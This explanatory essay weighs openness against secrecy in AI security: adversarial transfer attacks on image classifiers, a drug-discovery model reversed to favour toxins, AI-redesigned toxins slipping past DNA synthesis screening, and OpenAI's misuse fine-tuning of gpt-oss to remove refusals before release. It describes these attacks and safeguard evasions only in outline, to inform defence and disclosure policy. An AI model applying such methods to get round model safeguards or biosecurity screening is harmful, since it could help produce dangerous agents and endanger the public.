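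More than 600 scientists disagree and have asked the EU to reject indiscriminate scanning. They argue that perceptual hashes are easy to evade, and that nobody can build a detector of new images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. At a 2% error rate, a person with 10,000 innocent photos would have about 200 false matches, so Apple's threshold of 30 would flag almost everyone with a library that size. Raising the threshold to several hundred would let most offenders with smaller collections go undetected.

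Negotiators plan to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary exemption, which cannot be used to scan encrypted messages, will continue to apply.

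## Image classifiers: does announcing a defence weaken it?

The value of secrecy like Apple's is easier to measure for image classifiers, because many of them are public. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tests how much an attacker gains from learning only whether a classifier's developer has hardened it. The attacker gained something in most comparisons, but never much more than one percentage point.

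### Attacks prepared on another model

An attacker with white-box access to a classifier can use its parameters to calculate which small changes to a picture will make the classifier fail. Companies rarely allow such access. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead alters the picture using a surrogate, a similar model that is publicly available, and then sends it to the company's model. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Fenaux and colleagues chose transfer attacks because the usual precautions, keeping parameters secret and limiting queries, do little against them. The attacker doesn't need the company's parameters and may succeed with a single picture.

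The researchers used two standard image collections: CIFAR-10, with tiny images in 10 categories, and ImageNet, with larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker could change each value by at most 8 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet, so that a person would not notice the changes.

The defender's payoff is the probability that the target still gives the right answer:

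*u*(*S*, *T*) = Pr[ *T*(*A*(*S*, *x*, *y*)) = *y* ]

Here *x* is the original picture, *y* its correct label, *S* the surrogate, *A* the attack and *T* the target. The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate, 1 − *u*, so one side gains what the other loses. The error rate includes pictures the target would have misclassified without an attack.

### Robust training and its cost in accuracy

Robust training is the most common way to harden a classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described it as a contest within the training process. For each picture, a program searches for the permitted change *δ* that misleads the model most, then adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to reduce the resulting error:

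minimise over *θ* the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

*L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The search typically makes training more than ten times slower, although faster versions exist.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the objective in two so that developers could choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Their method minimises the average of

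*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *w* × max *L*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′))

where *f* is the model and *x*′ an altered version of *x*. The first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary pictures. The second penalises answers that change when someone alters the picture, and *w* sets its weight. Zhang and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with different weights and tested it against white-box attacks.

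| Weight on robustness, *w* | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing *w* from 0.1 to 1 lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 18.2 points. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowered ordinary accuracy by slightly more, but raised accuracy under attack by only 6.0 points. On handwritten digits, an easier task, increasing *w* over the same range lowered ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

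Zhang and colleagues also constructed a case in which no classifier can do well both with and without an attack. Inputs lie along a line, and the correct label switches between "positive" and "negative" at intervals no longer than the distance an attacker can move a point. A classifier that follows every switch makes no errors without an attack, but an attacker can make it fail every time by pushing each point across a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The example shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but not that image classifiers must have one, since people still recognise real photographs after an attacker has altered them.

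Among the models that Fenaux and colleagues collected, the defended ones were somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures, on average. On CIFAR-10, the undefended models averaged 94.02% and the defended ones 87.72%. On ImageNet, the averages were 75.78% and 71.66%. The two groups contain different architectures, so the gaps of 6.3 and 4.1 points combine the effects of defence and architecture.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a closely related architecture. The defended models lost an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, where the gap was about twice the one Fenaux and colleagues found. Without a defence, the architectures behind the defended ImageNet models reach a median of 83.12%, well above the 75.78% average of the undefended models that Fenaux and colleagues used. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories,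 the loss was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when counting only exact architecture matches. Bunzel took the undefended scores from published sources instead of retesting the models, so differences in testing may account for some of the loss.

As methods have improved, defences have come to reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures by less. Bunzel found that the average ordinary accuracy of new defended ImageNet models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes test results for two defended models with the same architecture, Swin-B. The 2024 model was more accurate than the 2022 model on both ordinary pictures (79.1% against 75.3%) and attacked ones (53.1% against 38.8%).

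Hardening a model can also sacrifice less accuracy when the threat model is narrower. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence designed specifically against transfer attacks from public models. The defended model kept 62% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest such attack, compared with 36% for the best model with ordinary robust training, and lost almost no accuracy on unaltered pictures. But the defence assumes that the attacker does not have the model's parameters, so the company has to keep them secret.

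Sanderson and colleagues note that robust training may also widen differences in accuracy between groups, even when the training data is balanced.

### What happens when the attacker matches the defender

Fenaux and colleagues ran nine published attacks on 181 models, using 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of hardened classifiers. The researchers used its least robust, median and most robust models as defended surrogates. The table gives the targets' average error rates across all nine attacks, with the median model as the defended surrogate.

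| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98% | 77.41% | 26.83% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 21.28% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22% | 57.43% | 32.38% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 32.56% |

On average, attackers did better when their surrogate matched the target, with both defended or both undefended. Against undefended targets, undefended surrogates caused 49.2 points more error than the best of the three defended surrogates on CIFAR-10, and 25.1 points more on ImageNet. Matching mattered less against defended targets. Even the worst defended surrogate caused more error than the undefended ones, but only by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 points on ImageNet.

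The pattern did not hold for every attack. Two weak attacks, BIA and SSAH, did slightly better against defended ImageNet models when they used an undefended surrogate. Another attack, LGV, worked well against undefended targets even when it started from a defended surrogate, perhaps because it retrains the surrogate, which weakens its defence.

The attacker apparently doesn't need an especially robust surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues tried ten defended surrogates of increasing robustness and found that correlations between robustness and attack success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. They concluded that robustness was not a significant factor, but with only ten models they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

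The researchers' most useful result for developers is that earlier tests, which used only undefended surrogates, underestimated attacks. The best attack using an undefended surrogate added 4.61 points to the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models. The best attack using a defended surrogate added 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the researchers reported a 2.15-fold increase. A developer who relied on the usual tests could therefore have published, in good faith, a model card that greatly overstated the model's resistance. The card should say which surrogates the testers used.

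An earlier sign of this came in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues attacked a defended CIFAR-10 model with adversarial images made on other models, called surrogates. The defended model classified 84.39% of the images correctly when the surrogate was undefended, and 66.00% when the surrogate was defended. Researchers have been slow to move away from undefended surrogates. A table of combined attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) still uses four surrogates with standard training.

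Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, confirmed half of the pattern. They trained defended versions of 36 architectures and used some of them in transfer attacks on ImageNet pictures. Defended targets were right 48.09% of the time against attacks from undefended surrogates and 13.16% of the time against attacks from defended ones. Unlike Fenaux and colleagues, they found that defended surrogates also worked better against undefended targets, reducing accuracy to 26.58%, compared with 32.88% for undefended surrogates. They used a different attack and allowed changes of up to 16 in each colour value, four times the ImageNet limit in the other study. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

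### Hidden and announced choices

If matching helps, an attacker would benefit from knowing what the defender chose. Fenaux and colleagues compared two games to measure how much. In the Nash game, both sides choose without seeing the other's choice, and the solution is a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. In the Stackelberg game, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. The difference between the attacker's payoffs in the two games is how much disclosure helps the attacker.

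VNI-FGSM, one of the strongest of the nine attacks, led to these error rates on ImageNet:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender always uses a defended model, the attacker will use a defended surrogate and cause an error rate of 36.41%. The defender would then prefer an undefended model, which has an error rate of 34.84% against that surrogate, but the attacker would respond with an undefended surrogate and raise the error rate to 58.16%. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so both sides have to randomise.

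Let *q* be the probability that the defender uses an undefended model. The defender's best *q* makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*)

This gives *q* = 6.40 / 29.72, or 21.53%, and an error rate of 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker picks. By the same calculation, the attacker's best mix uses an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time. If the defender has to announce a fixed choice, the defended model is best, with an error rate of 36.41%. Disclosure therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, or 17 of the 5,000 test pictures.

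Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.05 to 1.04 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 to 0.64 on ImageNet. A real attacker would also choose the best attack for the situation. When the calculation included that choice, disclosure hurt the defender only on ImageNet, by 0.18 points.

They call the reduction non-trivial, which seems too strong. They give no margins of error for these differences, and a different selection of models could easily change such small numbers. The defence itself matters far more than keeping it secret. In the VNI-FGSM example, a defence that the attacker knows about reduces the error rate from 58.16% to 36.41%, which is 64 times as large as the reduction from hiding it.

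Most of that small benefit comes from randomising. A defender who always uses a defended model and keeps quiet about it still has a 36.41% error rate if the attacker guesses correctly, which is likely because defending is the obvious choice. A defender who randomises could publish the 21.53% figure and still have a 36.07% error rate, as long as the attacker cannot tell which model will handle a given picture. Fenaux and colleagues leave out this possibility because the defender in their Stackelberg game can announce only a fixed choice. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) cites work showing that a player who moves first keeps the advantage when committing to probabilities instead of a single action.

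Randomising also has practical problems. If the service picks a model at random for each picture, an attacker who can keep resubmitting the same picture will reach the undefended model about once in five tries. If it picks a model once and keeps it, the attacker can test whether that model is defended. On CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM with an undefended surrogate fools undefended models 85.55% of the time and defended ones 15.68%, so ten test pictures would usually be enough to tell.

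Another assumption of the game is that every picture comes from an attacker. If all errors are equally bad and the attacker uses VNI-FGSM with the better surrogate, then on the study's averages an undefended ImageNet model would make fewer errors overall than a defended one unless attackers sent more than about 16% of the pictures. The threshold for CIFAR-10 is about 10%. A company might reasonably decide not to harden a classifier that sorts holiday photos, but it would probably harden one that screens luggage even if attacks were rare, since a single missed weapon could matter more than many needless searches.

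When the same game uses the results of Awad and colleagues, disclosure no longer hurts the defender. The attacker should always use a defended surrogate. The defender would then do better with an undefended model, which is wrong 73% of the time, compared with 87% for a defended one, and could announce that choice without doing worse. This calculation uses averages and is not a reason to give up on defences, but it shows how much the value of secrecy depends on the attack and on how far the attacker may alter a picture.

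### Security through obscurity

Security engineers have a rule that a defence should still work when the enemy knows about it. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply the rule to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy, which can create a false sense of security and discourage people from finding and reporting flaws.

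Some early defences for image classifiers hid the gradients, which indicate how each pixel affects the answer. *Wild Patterns* (2017) explains that attackers could easily get around this by using a surrogate model. Zhang and colleagues list five defences of this type whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 0% and 15% under white-box attack, while their own robust training kept accuracy at about 57%. Relying on hidden gradients would have been a serious mistake, but robust training is still useful after its developer announces it.

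Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, offer the first game-theoretic proof in favour of openness. In their model, hackers choose which systems to search for flaws, which well-meaning hackers report and malicious ones exploit. A closed system costs more to examine, and a flaw is usually worth more to a malicious hacker than to a well-meaning one. If examining a system costs $10,000, a well-meaning hacker hoping for a $5,000 reward will go elsewhere, but a malicious one expecting $100,000 will still search it. Secrecy therefore drives away more well-meaning hackers than malicious ones, which makes the malicious ones more likely to find a flaw first.

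Secrecy could still work if it kept everyone away, but Park and Park consider that unlikely for a system that interests many people. If the expected number of hackers examining it is five, the chance that nobody does is below 1%. Their proof assumes that there are enough hackers and that at least some of the well-meaning ones can examine open systems at no cost. It covers only who finds a flaw first, not whether anyone repairs it.

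The two studies reach opposite conclusions because they include different participants. Fenaux and colleagues include only an attacker and a defender, so nobody can use the disclosed information to help. In Park and Park's model, outsiders help by reporting flaws that the owner can fix. That model fits ordinary software better. Image classifiers fall in between, because outside researchers exposed the hidden-gradient defences, but the general weakness to altered pictures has no quick fix. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI than computer security, partly because flaws are similarly hard to fix.

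Developers can publish how a randomised defence works while keeping its random values secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, but allows the defence to use fresh random values that the attacker cannot see, provided their probability distribution is public. Cryptographers make the same distinction between a public method and a secret key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) used this principle to design a defence for image classifiers in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*. It makes sense to keep a key secret because its owner can replace it after a leak much more easily than a whole model.

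Fenaux and colleagues measured how much it helps an attacker to know whether an image classifier has a defence, when the attack makes barely visible changes to images. They did not test the effect of publishing the architecture, the training data or the exact defence, which could help an attacker more. They also did not test language models, although they mention Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that publicise their defences. The developer of a classifier like the ones they studied can safely say that it has a defence and publish its accuracy with and without attacks. Customers need those numbers to judge whether the loss of ordinary accuracy is worth it. The developer can share more sensitive details only with trusted parties, as managed access does with research data in biology.

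## DNA synthesis screening: closing a gap and limiting who sees the details

Withholding details is easier to justify in chemistry and biology, where a published result could help someone make a poison. In 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that designed medicines with machine-learning software, had to decide how much of such a result to release. Its software penalized molecules likely to be toxic. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited the company to speak at a conference about how people might misuse this technology. Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins admitted in their report that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us", although the company had worked on neurotoxins and Ebola.

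*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins that reproduces part of the report, describes how the team then reversed the toxicity score so that the software favoured poisons. In under six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's criteria, including known chemical weapons and unfamiliar molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The company could hardly stop predicting toxicity to prevent this, because it needs those predictions to keep medicines safe.

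Nobody made the molecules, so their toxicity remained a prediction. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the threat "unreasonable" and pointed out that the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. That is a fair objection to the more alarming headlines, but it matters less for the company's own lesson, which was that it had failed to notice an obvious misuse of a tool it had built.

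The team withheld the details of its method from readers but let the journal's reviewers see them. Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. After publication, Ekins spoke to White House staff and to government experts on chemical weapons. In 2023 the team published ten recommendations, including ethics training, waiting lists for new tools, and a statement of possible misuse in every relevant paper. Ekins has since asked whether the experiment should have happened, and advises researchers to weigh benefits and risks before they start. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use* uses the case to argue that training and good intentions are not enough without attention to the social setting in which scientists work. The company's history supports this, since its experienced scientists thought about misuse only after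 an invitation from outsiders.

### How DNA makers check orders

A poison or virus designed on a computer is harmless until someone makes it. Biologists who want to test a new protein usually order DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Many of these companies check who the customer is and use software to compare the order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software flags an order, staff look into it and may ask the customer what the DNA is for.

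The screening method assumes that dangerous proteins have sequences similar to those of known dangerous proteins. AI design tools weaken that assumption because they can generate a protein with a very different sequence but the same shape as a known one, and perhaps the same function. Medical researchers value the tools for the same ability.

In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available design tools could rewrite a toxin so that screening software missed it. They began with one toxin. The researchers recount in a Microsoft Research podcast that two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran thousands of rewritten versions through their software, which failed to flag them. A White House biosecurity official called the result the field's first "zero day", security engineers' term for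 a flaw that defenders did not know about.

### The study and the update

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported the larger study that followed in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They chose 72 proteins, including 62 toxins that were subject to export controls or raised similar concerns and 10 proteins from viruses. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), they used three open-source models to generate 76,080 redesigned sequences and sent them to four developers of screening software.

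Many redesigned proteins would not work. To find the ones that might, the team used other software to predict how each would fold, then scored each on the confidence of the prediction and on how closely the predicted shape matched the original protein's. Variants that scored well on both were more likely to have kept their function, so screening most needed to catch them.

Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the software flagged nearly all the proteins in their natural form. The tools differed widely on the most likely redesigned variants, in some cases flagging hardly any. The developers then updated their software. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives an average detection rate of 97% after the update.

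The 97% figure covers only the variants most likely to work, not all 76,080. It is also an average across four tools, so one tool could have caught only 88% if the other three caught everything. However, AIChE reports that each updated version missed just a few percent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a later review, is more cautious. It describes an evaluation of four screening systems in which "some of the recently updated tools" could detect proteins of concern, and repeats the researchers' warning that advances in design will soon require stronger screening.

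No one knows how many of the variants in the missed 3% would work as toxins, because the team made none of them. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that laboratory tests would be an important check but that treaties against biological weapons might rule them out (WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*). The improvement still shows developers of screening software that the tools could adapt to this kind of redesign within months.

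### False alarms for ordinary customers

Software that flags less familiar sequences may also flag more harmless ones. The study's abstract reports greatly improved detection but gives no false positive rate, and neither does Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, a feature on the work. This omission is unfortunate because almost everyone who orders DNA has a legitimate purpose. Twist has referred orders to the police fewer than five times in ten years, according to James Diggans, its head of biosecurity and a co-author of the study. Diggans thinks the number of people attempting misuse "may be very close to zero". Referrals exclude any orders that the software and staff failed to notice, but even if there were many of these, nearly all the alarms would still involve honest customers.

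*Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence* provides some evidence on how screening tools handle ordinary orders. In a blind test by the US standards agency, every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. The 97% figure counts both missed dangers and false alarms as errors, so if half the test sequences were harmless, a tool could reach 97% and still wrongly flag up to 6% of the harmless ones.

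Suppose a company receives 50,000 orders a month and its software wrongly flags 1% of them (these figures are invented). Staff have 500 needless cases to review. If an update doubled the rate to 2%, and each case took half an hour, the company would need another 250 hours of staff time a month. Customers would wait longer for their DNA, mostly those who study toxins and viruses to treat disease. Preventing a pandemic may well justify this, but companies need to know the rate of false flags before they can decide how sensitive to make the software.

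*Beyond sequence similarity* explains that screening databases define sequences of concern mainly by the organism they come from, so software flags harmless genes from regulated organisms and can miss dangerous ones from elsewhere. Judging an order by what the protein does could reduce both errors, but scientists cannot yet reliably predict the function of an unfamiliar protein.

A shared definition would help in the meantime. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* compared four screening systems on 1.1 million test sequences and found that they agreed on more than 80%. For the remaining sequences, up to about 220,000, the handling of a customer's order could depend on which software the company uses. Disagreement is probably rarer on everyday orders, because the test set includes many uncontrolled relatives of controlled organisms. Experts then wrote common rules for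 controlled toxins, viruses that could cause a human pandemic, and several classes of low-risk genes.

### What the researchers published and what they held back

According to Wittmann, patching the flaw on the major screening platforms took a week or two. Deciding what to publish took longer, a year and a half to nearly two years. The team first told a small group of companies and officials. Jacob Beal, who worked on the updates at RTX BBN Technologies, suggested including anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since they were already close enough to the problem. In about July 2024 the team informed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members, and directed it to the updated software.

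Some experts wanted to publish everything so that others could reproduce the work and build better defences, while others thought the possible consequences too severe to share anything. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), the journal *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work. The researchers then restored much of what they had removed and put the rest under the control of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

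They decided what to restore by asking how much each item would add to what an attacker could already do with public tools. Tessa Alexanian, another co-author and IBBIS's technical lead, describes three tiers of restricted material.

| Material | Who can see it | Why the team restricted it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper, with its general method and overall results | Anyone | Not restricted |
| The redesigned sequences | Approved applicants | They would save an attacker some work |
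| The sequences with the screening result for each | Approved applicants | They show which ones the software missed |
| The complete code | Approved applicants | It would save an attacker from assembling the tools |

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the procedure. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality duty. IBBIS can lift restrictions when the risk subsides, and another organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment from the project pays for the scheme indefinitely. Alexanian says that most people with a recognisable institution and a reason should be given access, and that IBBIS will explain rejections and let applicants reply.

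### Is the arrangement a good one?

This arrangement improves on the 2022 case, where only the journal's reviewers saw the method and other scientists had to trust them. Developers of screening software can now apply for the sequences and test new products on them. Publishing more data also made the warning more persuasive. Alexanian recalls that researchers who had read several papers on AI and biological risk found this one more convincing because it contained measurements.

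The design tools are public, which weakens the restrictions. A skilled attacker could generate similar sequences without asking IBBIS, so withholding the sequences and code mainly slows down people with less expertise. The screening results are harder to replace. Results from before the update are now much less useful to an attacker, provided that companies have installed it, but results from after the update identify the 3% that the software still misses. If IBBIS could restrict only one thing, it should restrict the post-update results.

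This arrangement also raises a question of independence, because a critic who wants to check the study must apply to IBBIS, whose technical lead helped write it and which received an endowment from the project. The expert committee and written reasons reduce this problem but do not remove it. IBBIS could also publish how many people apply, how many it refuses and why. Researchers at little-known institutions could then see whether the checks exclude people like them.

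Nobody can recall a leaked file, even with a confidentiality agreement, which supports those who wanted to share nothing. But their policy would leave developers of new screening software to rediscover the flaw by themselves. Diggans wants researchers to repeat the test every six months because the study's design tools were already two years old when it was published. Regular tests would be much harder to run if each team had to start from nothing.

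### Screening rules in 2026

An update protects only the companies that install it. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) notes that most screening is still voluntary and that standards vary between companies. Several governments want to change this, as *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes.

| Place | Measure | Status |
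|---|---|---|
| United States | Recipients of federal research money must buy DNA from companies that screen | Framework issued in 2024; a presidential order in May 2025 called for a revised version, still pending in March 2026 |
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would make screening compulsory for private companies | Senators introduced it in January 2026 |
| European Union | Compulsory screening, with fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue | European Commission proposal of December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
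| United Kingdom | Guidance for companies and customers | Published in October 2024; voluntary |
| New Zealand | Compulsory screening | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |

The American bill could have effects well beyond the United States, because American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign companies would have to screen to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the rules could plausibly cover about half of global orders.

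Compulsory screening would burden small companies the most, since large ones can spread the cost over many more orders. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the rules could entrench the biggest firms, several of which support legislation. They suggest expanding the market for independent screening services, so that small companies would not have to build their own systems.

A law could also lock in an outdated method. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026) predicts that governments will require comparison with known sequences just as AI makes it less reliable. The danger depends on how legislators write the requirement. A company could comply with a law that requires a particular database while using software that misses every redesigned toxin, whereas a required detection rate on a test that officials regularly renew would force the company to keep up. The American bill includes compliance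 assessments, and Mehta and Hopkins add that screening mandates may become a formality without reliable ways to measure what the software detects. Such tests should include harmless orders, because otherwise companies could pass by flagging more of everything.

### Safeguards in the design tools

Developers could also try to prevent misuse earlier, in the AI models that design proteins, but few appear to do so. Shaping Tomorrow cites a February 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, which found documented safeguards for 3.2% of 1,196 biological models and documented risk assessments for 2.5%. Some developers may have taken precautions without recording them. Roughly one model in five is a fine-tuned version of another, and may lack safeguards because the original did.

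Developers can leave hazardous data out of training. In February 2026, biosecurity researchers proposed sorting biological data into five levels by how much it could help a model gain dangerous abilities, with stricter controls at each level. Most data would stay open. Excluding hazardous data has an advantage over screening individual requests, because a model that never learned from the data has less to reveal. But if the model's weights are public, someone who obtains the data elsewhere can fine-tune the model on it. Developers of open-weight language models face the same problem.

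Restricting the data would hinder researchers who need it for vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. Developers can measure this loss by training two otherwise identical models, one with the restricted data and one without, and comparing them on those tasks. They should report the loss separately for work on dangerous viruses, because an average over all of biology would make it look negligible. A model that is 1% worse overall might be nearly useless to a team developing a vaccine against one of the excluded viruses.

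Another option is to keep the data and control who uses the model. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose tiers of access and argue that these would also make it possible to oversee how people use a tool. Companies that run general chatbots can already restrict biology questions on their own servers, but many biological design tools are free to download. An academic group that wanted to control access would have to host its model and check its users for years, often after its grant had run out.

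*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from the American engineering biology consortium EBRC, objects that developers cannot tell which tools need such control until security experts specify the threats. This seems right, because a model that predicts how proteins fold and one that designs new viral proteins need different restrictions. A rule for all "biological AI" would burden thousands of scientists with little benefit. A threat model would at least let a developer restrict one function and leave the others open.

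Wittmann doubts that controls on the models can provide most of the protection. A company can look at a generated image and decide that its model should not have produced it, but a protein sequence does not show what it will be used for. "There is no bad protein," Wittmann says. The customer's identity, the rest of the order and the stated use help distinguish a vaccine laboratory from an attacker. A DNA maker can check these, but the developer of a downloaded model cannot.

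## Open-weight language models: testing misuse before an irreversible release

Developers who release a language model's weights can no longer block requests, ban accounts or repair safeguards after someone gets past them. They also cannot recall copies of the weights, so they have to look for dangers before release.

Withholding the weights also denies benefits to people, most of whom have no interest in misuse. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, researchers can examine the model directly, and small companies can build on it without paying to train their own.

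### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI took the precaution of releasing only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) lists the misuses it feared, including fake news, impersonation in emails and automated abuse on social media. It also lists benefits, such as help with writing and programming. OpenAI released a larger version in May. By November, when it released the full model with 1.5 billion parameters, it had found "minimal evidence of misuse".

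The delay gave OpenAI time to study how people used the smaller versions, although this could not show what people would do with the largest one. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the delay helped, because others could easily reproduce the work. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says that staged release did not catch on, and that companies instead tested their models and added safeguards before launch. A leak can also cut a staged release short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

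### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before releasing open weights, developers had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that such tests cover only the released version, which an attacker can alter. Before the company released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, they trained the larger one for misuse and measured how dangerous it became.

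They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They produced one version that almost never refused unsafe requests, and others specialised for biology and for hacking.

The researchers compared the results with those of three models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared them with those of OpenAI's o3, a closed model whose abilities the company had judged to be below "High" under its internal rules on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker could get by jailbreaking it.

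| Tests | gpt-oss after misuse training, against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Level on some tests, ahead on others |
| Biology, four tests with SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1, the only one tested |
| Hacking contests | Worse | No comparison |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | No comparison |

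The tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, are less reassuring than OpenAI's own because gpt-oss matched o3 on them. OpenAI still considered that level below "High", but it was not necessarily far below. OpenAI was already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology.

The extra training hardly made gpt-oss better at hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but on a live system they would attract attention. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches, weaknesses that have little to do with hacking. Later models were likely to improve in all these respects through ordinary development,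 so the result was reassuring only in the short term.

Wallace and colleagues also thank SecureBio, METR and Daniel Kang, who studies hacking by AI agents, for their feedback. They do not report what these reviewers recommended, so readers cannot tell whether anyone advised against the release or asked for changes. The team describes its training methods only in outline and did not publish the versions trained for misuse, which seems right because those versions would add little for a customer.

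OpenAI released the models, and the researchers write that their findings contributed to the decision. Their paper covers only the risk side of a dual-use analysis. It does not describe the benefits OpenAI expected or how much extra risk the company would have accepted in return.

### Is a small increase in risk acceptable?

Wallace and colleagues gave considerable weight to marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing models. If an attacker can download DeepSeek R1 and get nearly the same help, withholding gpt-oss protects hardly anyone and deprives many people of a useful model. This is a good argument for a single release if the comparison is fair. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI did not give the rival models the same misuse training, which would probably have brought them closer to gpt-oss or ahead of it.

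The argument becomes weaker when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose each new model scores three points higher than the best one available on a test of dangerous knowledge, and each developer calls that a small step. After ten releases, the score has risen by 30 points, even though each step was small. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk too. Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of their results have margins of error several points wide, so a developer could mistake a real three-point increase for no increase.

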